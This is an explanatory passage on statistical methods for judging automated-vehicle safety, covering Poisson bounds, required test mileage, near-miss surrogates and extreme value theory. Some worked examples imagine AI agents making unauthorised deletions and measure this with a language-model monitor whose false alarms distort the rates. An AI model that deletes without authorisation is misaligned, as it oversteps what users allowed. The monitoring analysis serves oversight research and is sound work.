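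In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted much broader rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists the new regulation as number 185. It too requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But it relies on more than a comparison with a model, because manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report how the cars perform on the road.

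### Britain's two tests

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles to guide decisions about which vehicles to authorise. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them.

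The two aims refer to different people. Whether the roads become safer depends on the real drivers the vehicles replace, including the drunk and distracted ones, while the careful and competent driver is a legal standard. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already judges human drivers by this standard. Courts apply it to a particular piece of driving after the event, so they don't need a crash rate, but a government authorising a whole fleet in advance needs some way to measure the standard.

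In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles, which cover controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. Its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), says that vehicles must meet a higher standard than the average human driver. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government plans to put the final statement of principles before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework to be ready late that year.

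### Is matching people enough?

The argument for accepting the average driver as the standard is that more people would die if deployment were delayed until machines were much safer. Scanlon and colleagues cite Kalra and Groves (2017), who found that introducing a system slightly safer than human drivers early would benefit society more than waiting for a much safer one. If the machine replaces a representative share of human driving and has fewer crashes, the total number of crashes falls, even if it drives less well than the best people.

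But a robotaxi may not replace a representative share of human driving. Suppose that drunk drivers account for 2% of miles and crash ten times as often per mile as sober ones. If sober drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. A machine that matches this average would cause 18% more crashes if it replaced only sober drivers, but 88% fewer if it replaced only drunk ones. So it could make the roads safer if people used it to get home from bars, and more dangerous if they used it to commute. A passenger who would never drive drunk can also reasonably ask for a crash rate below 1.18.

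Others think even a clear improvement on the average would not be enough. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, questions whether society should accept present risks as the standard when more than 40,000 people die on American roads each year. It also notes that most driving is routine, so a small fleet rarely encounters the complicated situations in which people may do better than the machine. After analysing nearly 3,000 crashes, near-crashes and similar events, it identifies blind turns, hills and hidden pedestrians as likely difficulties for automated cars. These are predictions from recordings of human drivers, not measured failures of current systems.

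An average could hide a weakness in particular situations. A system might have half as many crashes as people overall and still hit more pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. RoSPA, the British accident-prevention charity, also warns that overall comparisons can mask how much people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

This is the main argument for a standard that doesn't depend on comparison with people. Safety engineers distinguish a positive risk balance, which means less harm overall than before, from the absence of unreasonable risk, which they assess hazard by hazard. Under the second standard, a manufacturer that knew about the parked vans and could fix the problem would have to do so, however good its overall record. The new UN rules require both the absence of unreasonable risk and human-level performance, and meeting one requirement does not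 satisfy the other.

Deciding what counts as unreasonable is difficult. No driver can stop for a pedestrian who appears two metres in front of a moving car, so a regulator needs some idea of what was achievable. Scanlon and colleagues note that assessments of individual hazards also use human performance for this purpose. A regulator that stops comparing machines with the average driver may therefore still have to judge what an attentive person would have done, and its judgement will be only as good as its model of that person.

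## How much observation do rare events require?

Researchers need enough events to measure a rate, whichever people they choose as the comparison group. Google's cars had two severe crashes in 1.3 million miles, which was too few to show whether their crash rate differed from that of human drivers. When software has to find rare events, false alarms can also outnumber the real events.

### What a count of zero means

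Statisticians usually model rare events with the Poisson distribution. It assumes that events happen one at a time, independently of each other and at a constant rate per unit of exposure. If the rate is *r* and the exposure is *m*, the expected number of events is *rm*, and the chance of seeing exactly *k* events is:

P(*k*) = e^(−*rm*) × (*rm*)^*k* ÷ *k*!

For no events, this reduces to e^(−*rm*). A clean record is therefore possible even if the true rate is well above zero. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time:

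e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *rm* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *m*

An agent that makes no unauthorised deletions in 1,000 sessions could still have a true rate as high as 3 per 1,000 sessions. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that an international standard for driving automation uses the formula behind this estimate to set test distances.

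By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had been in no crashes with a serious or fatal injury in three of their five cities. The last column applies the formula to each city's mileage.

| City | Cars' miles (millions) | Crashes expected of people | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit for the cars' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
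| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

A record with no events shows that the cars do better than people only if people would be expected to have at least three events over the same exposure. Los Angeles easily meets this threshold, but Atlanta does not. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that people would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

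Whether Austin's upper limit falls below the human rate depends on the convention used for the interval. Published intervals usually leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end, which raises the 3 in the formula to 3.7. Austin's upper limit is then about 0.175, which is no lower than the human rate.

The zero counts may also omit some crashes. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the injury, and it marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report before publication.

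When at least one event has been observed, the exact 95% interval contains every rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of that many events or more and at least a 2.5% chance of that many or fewer. For ten observed events, the interval for the expected number runs from 4.8 to 18.4, and for a hundred it runs from 81 to 122.

### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For a fleet with no deaths at all:

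miles = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Even if no one died, the result would show only that the cars were no worse than people. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. If *h* is the human rate and *a* is the automated cars' true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is:

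miles = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*h* − *a*))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. For cars that are 20% safer than people, the formula gives about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths and the cars in about 99. Cars that are 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. If researchers accepted a 50% chance of missing the improvement, about 5 billion miles would be enough for the cars that are 20% safer.

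Large improvements take much less driving to demonstrate, but the formula is unreliable for them because it relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than about 30 events. For cars that are 80% safer, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than even a fleet with no deaths would need. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

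Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths. The human rate has also returned to nearly the same level, at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). But Waymo's record isn't free of deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the path of another vehicle and died. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to compare deaths statistically, and it doesn't report them separately. At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would reach 580 million miles around the start of 2028. A fair test would also need a human death rate for the streets where Waymo drives.

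The cars have driven enough miles to answer questions about injuries. Across all five cities, they had three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while people would have had about 58 over the same distance. The confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even its upper end is 85% below the human figure. Three events are enough to establish a difference that large but not a small one, and dividing the record into types of crash soon leaves too few events. For example, Waymo counts 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment for its cars and 13 for people, a difference that could be due to chance.

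The human death rate also changes while self-driving cars accumulate test miles. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles were 1.73 in 1994, 1.09 in 2013 and 1.19 in 2024. The rate then fell by about 8% from 2024 to 2025, which is more than the 5% improvement that would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate. A company that ran such a test would be comparing its cars with a human death rate that had changed since the test began.

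### Which record limits the comparison?

A rate ratio is uncertain because of chance in both counts. If the machine had *a* events and people had *b*, an approximate 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by a factor to the ratio multiplied by it, where:

factor = e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

When two crash rates are compared, the precision depends mostly on the smaller crash count. Waymo vehicles had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% below the human rate. With the full human record of 17.8 billion miles, the formula gives a reduction between 59% and 79%. With only 10 million human miles, or about 16 crashes, the range would be 48% to 84%. Beyond 100 million human miles, extra human data make almost no difference, because the 34 Waymo crashes limit the precision.

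The human count is likely to be smaller than the agent count, because AI agents' logs are fuller than records of people's work. Suppose researchers found 1,000 events among agents and 10 among people. The factor would be 1.86, so if the estimated ratio were 3, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.6. Observing ten times as many agent sessions would leave the factor at 1.86, while doubling the amount of human observation would reduce it to about 1.56.

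### Events that come in clusters

The Poisson model fails if one event makes others more likely, or if some users or places have much higher rates than others. Real agent sessions show such clustering. Suppose researchers find 40 unauthorised deletions in 20,000 sessions, a rate of 2 per 1,000. If the deletions were independent, the 95% interval would be 1.4 to 2.7 per 1,000. But if eight users each had five deletions, perhaps because of how they had set up their folders, the researchers have in effect seen only eight independent events, and the interval widens to 0.9 to 3.9.

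Drawing many sessions from few users weakens the evidence even more when no events are observed. A thousand sessions without an event seem to limit the rate to 3 per 1,000, but if they all came from ten users, the agent could still misbehave for up to 26% of users.

Researchers can account for clustering by treating the user, or the place, as the unit of sampling. They draw users at random from their data, allowing repeats, keep all of each user's sessions together and recalculate the rate. They repeat this thousands of times and use the spread of the results to calculate an interval. This method works poorly with only a handful of users, and then the only real solution is to recruit more users.

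Machines also fail together, as people rarely do, because every copy runs the same software. Understanding AI reports that in early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A Poisson model would treat those crashes as independent. A better model would estimate how often such faults occur and how many crashes each one causes, even though years of driving may contain only one or two faults.

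### Software that changes during the count

Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. But developers of automated cars and AI agents keep releasing new versions. If an old version covered 100 million miles and its replacement has covered 10 million, both without an event, pooling the two records gives an upper bound of 0.027 events per million miles. The new version's record alone gives an upper bound of 0.3, which is 11 times higher.

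Waymo pools all its driverless miles, because splitting them by release would leave too few events for each release. This is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far, and recent releases carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. But a fault in the latest release could go unnoticed in pooled figures, so Waymo assesses each release separately before putting it on the road.

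An evaluator can keep one version unchanged for the whole count, or report each version's events and exposure separately and pool them only where evidence shows that they behave alike. Developers can also replay old sensor recordings through new software to find where its decisions differ. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice, but it works only if the sensors stay the same. A replay also can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new decisions.

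### Stopping when the numbers look good

A company that checks its results repeatedly and stops at the first favourable one has a better chance of passing than the stated 5%. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If a death occurs, the company might continue to 435 million miles and accept one death, then to 578 million and accept two. Each test alone has a 5% error rate, but the chance of passing at least one is 9.4%.

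The simplest remedy is to set the exposure and the pass mark before the test begins. Betschinske and colleagues note that a fleet that fails must start a new test rather than extend the old one.

Evaluators who want to check results as they come in can use Abraham Wald's sequential test. They choose two possible rates, such as the human rate and half of it, and track how many times more probable the data are under the lower rate. Each event halves this ratio, and each mile without an event raises it slightly. They accept the lower rate and pass the fleet if the ratio reaches 16, and stop without accepting it if the ratio falls to about 0.21. With these limits, a fleet at the human rate has about a 5% chance of wrongly passing, however often evaluators check the results, and a fleet at half the human rate has about an 80% chance of passing.

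Because of this freedom, a fleet without a death would need about 509 million miles to pass, instead of 275 million, and each death would add 127 million. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the test's main benefit is letting evaluators stop when the evidence is sufficient, rather than lowering the minimum distance.

### When false alarms outnumber real events

All these calculations assume that researchers know which events happened. Nobody can read every session of a widely used agent, so researchers rely on a detector, often another language model, to flag suspicious ones. Its sensitivity is the share of true events it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-events it leaves unflagged.

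Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 0.2% of 100,000 sessions, and that the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Behaviour occurred | Behaviour did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The detector flags about 1.2% of sessions, six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flags are correct. Most are false because almost all the sessions lack the event, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of those. Only 200 sessions contain the event, and it catches 90% of them.

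False alarms also distort comparisons. If people show the behaviour in 0.05% of sessions, the agents' true rate is four times as high. But the same detector would flag 1.04% of the human sessions, so the agents' flagged rate would be only 1.13 times the human one. If the detector were built for agents' logs and had only 98% specificity on human logs, it would flag 2.04% of the human sessions, and people would seem to misbehave more often than agents.

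Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening, which has the same problem. The flagged share consists of true events that the detector caught and non-events that it flagged by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case:

(0.01178 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00178 ÷ 0.89 = 0.002

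That recovers the true rate of 0.2%, but only because the specificity is known exactly. With the same flagged share, small errors in the assumed specificity change the answer greatly:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 99.2% | 0.42% |
| 99.1% | 0.31% |
| 99.0% | 0.20% |
| 98.9% | 0.09% |
| 98.8% | −0.02% |

An error of a fifth of a percentage point can double the estimate or make it negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% would give an estimate of 0.23%.

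To estimate the detector's specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, researchers would have to review about 38,000 sessions in which the behaviour did not occur, and the behaviour's estimated rate could still be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.31%. Reading 38,000 random sessions without the detector would be better, because the sample would typically contain about 76 real events and give a narrower interval of roughly 0.16% to 0.25%.

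### Reviewing flagged and unflagged sessions

Researchers can avoid most of this work by using the detector to decide which sessions people read. They divide the sessions into flagged and unflagged groups, review a random sample from each and weight the results by the size of the group:

true rate = flagged share × share of flags confirmed + unflagged share × share of misses found

This formula doesn't require the detector's sensitivity or specificity. In the invented case, reviewers could read all 1,178 flagged sessions and confirm 180 events, then read 3,000 unflagged sessions and, most probably, find none. The zero-event rule would then imply that at most 0.1% of the unflagged sessions, or about 99, contain an event, which puts the true rate between 0.18% and about 0.28%. Reading the same number of sessions (4,178) chosen at random would turn up about eight events and give a much wider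 interval, from 0.08% to 0.38%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Each missed event that reviewers find there stands for about 33 sessions, so finding one or two would change the estimate noticeably. If the detector gives a score instead of a yes or no, researchers can sample more heavily from sessions just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. They still need to sample some sessions with the lowest scores, because that is where a kind of misbehaviour the detector doesn't recognise would be.

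The method also assumes that the human reviewers are right. A reviewer who wrongly reported the behaviour in one of every thousand sessions without it would add about 99 events to the unflagged total, half as many as really occurred. A second reviewer should therefore check any event found among the unflagged sessions.

### Making dangerous situations more common

When an event has not happened yet and better sampling can't help, researchers can estimate its rate by extrapolating from near-misses, or by making dangerous situations more common in a simulation and correcting for the change. The second method is called importance sampling. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles in real traffic. A simulation could make this happen once every 10 miles and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If an automated car then had 50 such crashes in 100,000 simulated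 miles, they would count as 0.05 of a crash, giving an estimated real rate of 0.5 crashes per million miles.

Real traffic is harder to simulate because danger often comes from several drivers' decisions over a few seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, to train simulated drivers to choose when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one. Most moments of driving are uneventful and would have added almost nothing to the training, so the researchers removed them from the data and joined the critical moments that remained. They then weighted the results by how probable each manoeuvre was in naturalistic driving data.

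One study tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding simulated vehicles to what the car perceived. Its method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have. At the faster rate, 275 million miles would shrink to 2,750.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model of human traffic used to calculate the weights. If real drivers in the earlier example cut in once every 3,300 miles instead of every 10,000, the true crash rate would be about three times the estimate. Simulating more miles would narrow the interval without correcting this error. If the model gives a manoeuvre zero probability, the simulation never includes it. Rare manoeuvres matter most here, but they are also the hardest to model because even a large naturalistic study records few of them.

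Betschinske and colleagues add that simulated sensors don't yet fully reproduce the real world, and that choosing which situations to make more common gets harder as the number of variables grows. They also note that a car may handle two similar situations safely but fail in one between them, though testers often assume it won't. They review ten ways of reducing test mileage and conclude that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

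## Can near-misses stand in for crashes?

Counting deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so road-safety researchers often use a surrogate safety measure, such as the number of near-misses. The 100-Car study recorded 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes. If researchers could treat the two alike, they would have 12 times as many events to work with as they would from crashes alone.

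Whether near-misses can stand in for crashes depends on the purpose. If they have the same causes as crashes, they can help show what to fix. If they are more common among the drivers and at the places that have more crashes, they can be used to rank those drivers and places. Comparing a machine with people when the machine has crashed too rarely to give a rate requires that the number of near-misses predict the number of crashes. The evidence for shared causes is fairly good, but the evidence that near-misses predict the number of crashes is poor.

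### How close is close?

The most common measure of closeness is time to collision. For a car that is catching up with another in the same lane:

time to collision = gap between the cars ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10, has a time to collision of 30 ÷ (20 − 10) = 3 seconds. The value falls until someone brakes or steers away, so researchers often take the lowest value in each encounter. Time to collision misses steady tailgating, because the formula gives no value when both cars have the same speed, even if they are five metres apart on a freeway.

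Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car passes the same point 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. The measure suits junctions and crossings, and it works even when the two road users aren't on a collision course. But a driver who brakes hard to avoid the pedestrian arrives later, so a frightening encounter can have a post-encroachment time long enough to seem safe.

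Engineers at General Motors began counting traffic conflicts by eye in the late 1960s. *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) then proposed time to collision as an objective way to detect near-misses. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden developed the idea into a method for trained observers. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018) describes its current form. An observer at a junction notes which road user first brakes or swerves, how fast that person is going, and how much time is left before the two would collide.

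Speed matters because it determines how hard the driver has to brake. To stop before reaching a fixed point:

braking needed = speed ÷ (2 × time left)

A driver travelling at 50 km/h who is 1.5 seconds from a collision must brake at 4.6 m/s² to avoid it, which most drivers can manage. At 90 km/h, the driver must brake at 8.3 m/s², the hardest braking that Waymo assumes for its attentive reference driver. The Swedish method therefore uses both time and speed to classify whether a conflict is serious.

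### How many conflicts make a crash?

Hydén (1987), in *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation*, pictured traffic as a pyramid, with ordinary encounters at the base, conflicts above them, and injuries and deaths at the top. If the proportions of the pyramid were known and stable, a researcher could count conflicts near the bottom and calculate the number of crashes at the top. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, credit the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer with the corresponding formula:

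expected crashes = number of conflicts × crashes per conflict

Early Swedish work at urban junctions defined a conflict as serious if less than 1.5 seconds remained before a collision when someone took evasive action, and estimated roughly one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts. At that ratio, a junction with 50 serious conflicts a day would have about 18,000 a year, but only one crash every five or six years. An observer could estimate the conflict rate in a week or two.

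The ratio of near-crashes to crashes depends heavily on how each is defined. The 100-Car study had 11 near-crashes for every crash, because it counted any contact as a crash and only violent manoeuvres as near-crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, cite traffic simulation work that found about 20,000 conflicts per crash. The ratio can change even when the definitions are fixed; in SHRP 2 it rose from 1.7 to 3.6 as the database grew.

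The ratio between conflicts and accidents also varies with circumstances. *Relations Between Serious Conflicts and Traffic Accidents* (Hydén, 1975) compared the two at 50 junctions in Malmö and found that the relation depended mainly on the kind of road user involved and the average speed of the traffic. A single ratio for all conflicts would therefore be wrong for most junctions.

Laureshyn and Várhelyi seem undecided about how accurately serious conflicts can be converted into accident numbers. They report a strong statistical relation between serious conflicts and police-reported accidents, and say it allows a reasonably accurate estimate of the number of accidents, but later in the same manual they say the conversion is not very accurate. They also found that observers had applied the definition of a serious conflict more loosely than it was written. Precise video measurements showed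 that in many "serious" conflicts the road users would have missed each other by a fraction of a second. Software that applied the written rule strictly would produce different counts from those used to validate the method, so Laureshyn and Várhelyi expect an automated version to need new validation.

### Do near-misses have the same causes?

Guo and colleagues used the 100-Car recordings to check whether crashes and near-crashes come about in the same way. Reviewers had listed the factors that contributed to each event, such as drowsiness, an icy road or a flat tyre. Crashes averaged 2.04 factors and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the causes are the same, since a list of factors leaves out how the factors interacted.

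The mix of events was very different, however:

| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| No one else (single vehicle) | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Object in the road | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |

Half of the near-crashes involved a vehicle ahead, compared with about a fifth of the crashes. A third of the crashes, but only 6% of the near-crashes, involved no other vehicle. In most of these single-vehicle crashes, the driver ran off the road. A researcher who counted near-crashes without sorting them by type would therefore learn much more about how people follow other cars than about how they run off the road.

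Guo and colleagues also found that, in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly because an event counts as a near-crash only if someone takes evasive action. Guo and colleagues don't see the difference as an obstacle, because they weren't studying drivers' reactions as a risk factor. That is reasonable in a study of icy roads, but less so in a comparison between drivers, because failing to react is much of what makes one driver more dangerous than another.

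Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, examined the same recordings and reached a harsher conclusion. They looked only at events in which the instrumented car hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle ahead, and found a severe discrepancy between the crashes and the near-crashes. A likely reason is that the two happened in different driving conditions. In the slides for their talk *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud report that all but two of the 14 crashes happened in stop-start traffic, while the near-crashes they could measure happened at higher speeds.

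Jonasson and Rootzén concluded, to their surprise, that for this type of event the crashes, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance to safety. Their result does not refute that of Guo and colleagues, who pooled all types of event and asked a looser question. It also depends on only 29 of the 384 near-crashes, those with a radar signal good enough to measure time to collision, and these may not be typical.

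Sorting near-crashes by severity might produce better matches. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence at Virginia Tech, points out that this is difficult because there is no impact to measure. In July 2026 the centre published *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*. Raters followed a written protocol to judge the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, and the researchers compared these with the study's four levels of crash and with uneventful driving. They concluded that near-crashes can inform models of moderate and high-severity events, but that their validity for extreme crashes still needs work. A surrogate would be most useful for extreme crashes, because they are too rare to count.

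### Do they rise and fall with crashes?

In the 100-Car data, each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. This may be partly because some people drove more than others and so had more of both.

Guo and colleagues also compared crash and near-crash counts across driving conditions and found almost perfect correlations. For road surface, near-crash counts accounted for 99% of the variation in crash counts. These counts were not adjusted for how much people drove in each condition. Dry roads had 51 of the 69 crashes and 654 of the 760 near-crashes, largely because people do most of their driving on dry roads. Any event that happens more often when people drive more would probably correlate with crashes just as well.

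The number of near-crashes per crash is more informative, and it varied with conditions. It was about 13 on dry roads and 8 on wet ones. It was 6 in free-flowing traffic and 27 in denser but steady traffic, although the last figure is based on only seven crashes. The researchers suggest that bad conditions leave less room for mistakes, and that drivers may pay more attention when there are more cars around.

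Davis and colleagues describe two large studies from the 1980s with equally uneven results. Crashes sometimes rose with conflicts, sometimes fell, and sometimes showed no relation to them. Conflicts may still be informative despite weak correlations. Hauer pointed out that even if researchers knew the number of conflicts and the ratio of crashes to conflicts exactly, crash counts would still vary by chance, and at a junction with one crash every few years, chance would account for most of the variation.

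Larger datasets reduce that problem. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used hard-braking data from Google's Android Auto, which is available for far more roads than crash records are. They compared it with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia, adjusting for road type, number of lanes and presence of ramps. Segments with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates in both states.

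But the relation was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model's coefficient for the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia (2^0.23 = 1.17) and 1.4% more in California (2^0.02 = 1.014). With 100,000 segments, even an effect that small is statistically significant. Li, Shahane and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap. The braking data also came from recent months and the crashes from the previous decade, so the comparison could only detect risks that had stayed much the same. Using Virginia's coefficient to predict crashes in California would give badly wrong results.

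### What happens when researchers pool the two?

Guo and colleagues tested how adding near-crashes to crashes changes the results by calculating odds ratios for five risk factors, first from the crashes alone and then from both.

| Risk factor | Odds ratio, crashes only (95% interval) | Odds ratio, crashes and near-crashes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
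| Complex distracting task | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Road not dry | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
| Not daylight | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

Pooling crashes with near-crashes made every interval narrower and every estimate lower. Near-crashes make up 92% of the pooled events, so the pooled figure is close to the figure for near-crashes alone. Drowsy drivers had one crash for every 7 near-crashes, while other drivers had one for every 12, presumably because drowsy drivers are slower to take evasive action. Counting near-crashes doesn't capture this greater tendency to crash.

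Guo and colleagues conclude that estimates pooling crashes and near-crashes are conservative, meaning that a factor is at least as dangerous as the pooled data suggest. This holds for the five factors they tested, but their counts for traffic density show it is not a general rule. There were 7 crashes and 191 near-crashes in steady, denser traffic, and 41 crashes and 244 near-crashes in free-flowing traffic. The ratio of denser to free-flowing traffic is 7 ÷ 41 = 0.17 for crashes alone and 198 ÷ 285 = 0.69 for the pooled events. Pooling would therefore make the relative risk of denser traffic look about four times as high as crashes alone would, regardless of the amount of driving in each condition.

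The bias disappears only if both groups have the same number of near-crashes per crash. To know whether this is true of people and an automated car, we would already need data on enough of the car's crashes to estimate its ratio.

### Extrapolating from near-misses to contact

Instead of counting near-misses as if they were all equal, researchers can use how close each one came. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often something more extreme than anything in the data will occur, such as a flood higher than any on record. Applied to time to collision, a common version works as follows:

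1. Take the lowest time to collision in each encounter and reverse its sign, so that 2 seconds becomes −2 and contact becomes 0. Higher values now mean more danger.
2. Choose a threshold, such as −1.5, and keep only the encounters above it. The excess is how far each one went past the threshold, so an encounter that came within 0.9 seconds has an excess of 0.6.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. Theory suggests that the extremes of many kinds of data approach this form if the threshold is high enough.
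4. Extend the fitted curve to contact, where the excess equals 1.5 seconds, and read off the probability of getting that far.

The distribution has a scale, σ, which reflects how widely the excesses spread, and a shape, ξ, which governs how quickly the tail thins out. The probability that an excess is greater than *y* is:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y* ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

When ξ is zero, this becomes e^(−*y* ÷ σ). Suppose that the threshold is 1.5 seconds and the fitted scale is 0.25 seconds, so that *y* ÷ σ = 6 at contact. The answer then depends on the shape:

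| Shape | Calculation | Probability of contact | Crashes per 1,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Curve ends before contact | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.4^10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0 | e^(−6) | 0.0025 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6^(−10) | 0.009 | 9.1 |

The estimate varies almost ninetyfold between shapes of −0.1 and 0.1. A negative shape means that the excesses have an upper limit. With a shape of −0.2, the limit is 1.25 seconds past the threshold, so no encounter could come closer than 0.25 seconds and crashes would be impossible. Davis and colleagues describe a 1996 study that fitted extreme value distributions to three measures of closeness, using data from drivers in instrumented cars. The estimated probability of a crash was zero for all three measures.

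More data would narrow the range. If the true shape in this example were 0, the 95% interval from 100 conflicts would run from 0.0002 to 0.03, a factor of about 14 either way, under a standard large-sample approximation. With 1,000 conflicts, the factor would fall to 2.3. Those 1,000 conflicts would also include two or three actual crashes, and counting them would give a factor of about 3.5. Extrapolation is somewhat more precise than counting here, if the curve has the right form all the way to contact.

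A threshold that is too lenient lets ordinary driving into the sample, so the theory no longer applies, but one that is too strict leaves few encounters. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near-misses to real-time COR*, avoid choosing a threshold by using block maxima. They take only the most dangerous value from each fixed stretch of time and fit a related distribution, though they still have to decide how long the stretches should be.

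### How well have the predictions done?

Jonasson and colleagues applied the block maxima version to the 29 measurable near-crashes in the 100-Car data. The fitted shape parameter was −0.096, and the model predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, when there had been 14. The error is too large to blame on an imprecise shape estimate. A better explanation is that the near-crashes and the crashes came from different kinds of driving, one in queues and the other on faster roads.

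Extreme value theory assumes that crashes are the far end of the same process that produces near-misses. Davis and colleagues point out that if normal driving and close calls are separate populations, data from normal driving will not in general be enough to estimate crash probabilities. A crash in which the driver looks up late and brakes slightly too late belongs to the same process as a near-miss in which the driver brakes just in time, but a crash in which the driver never looks up probably doesn't.

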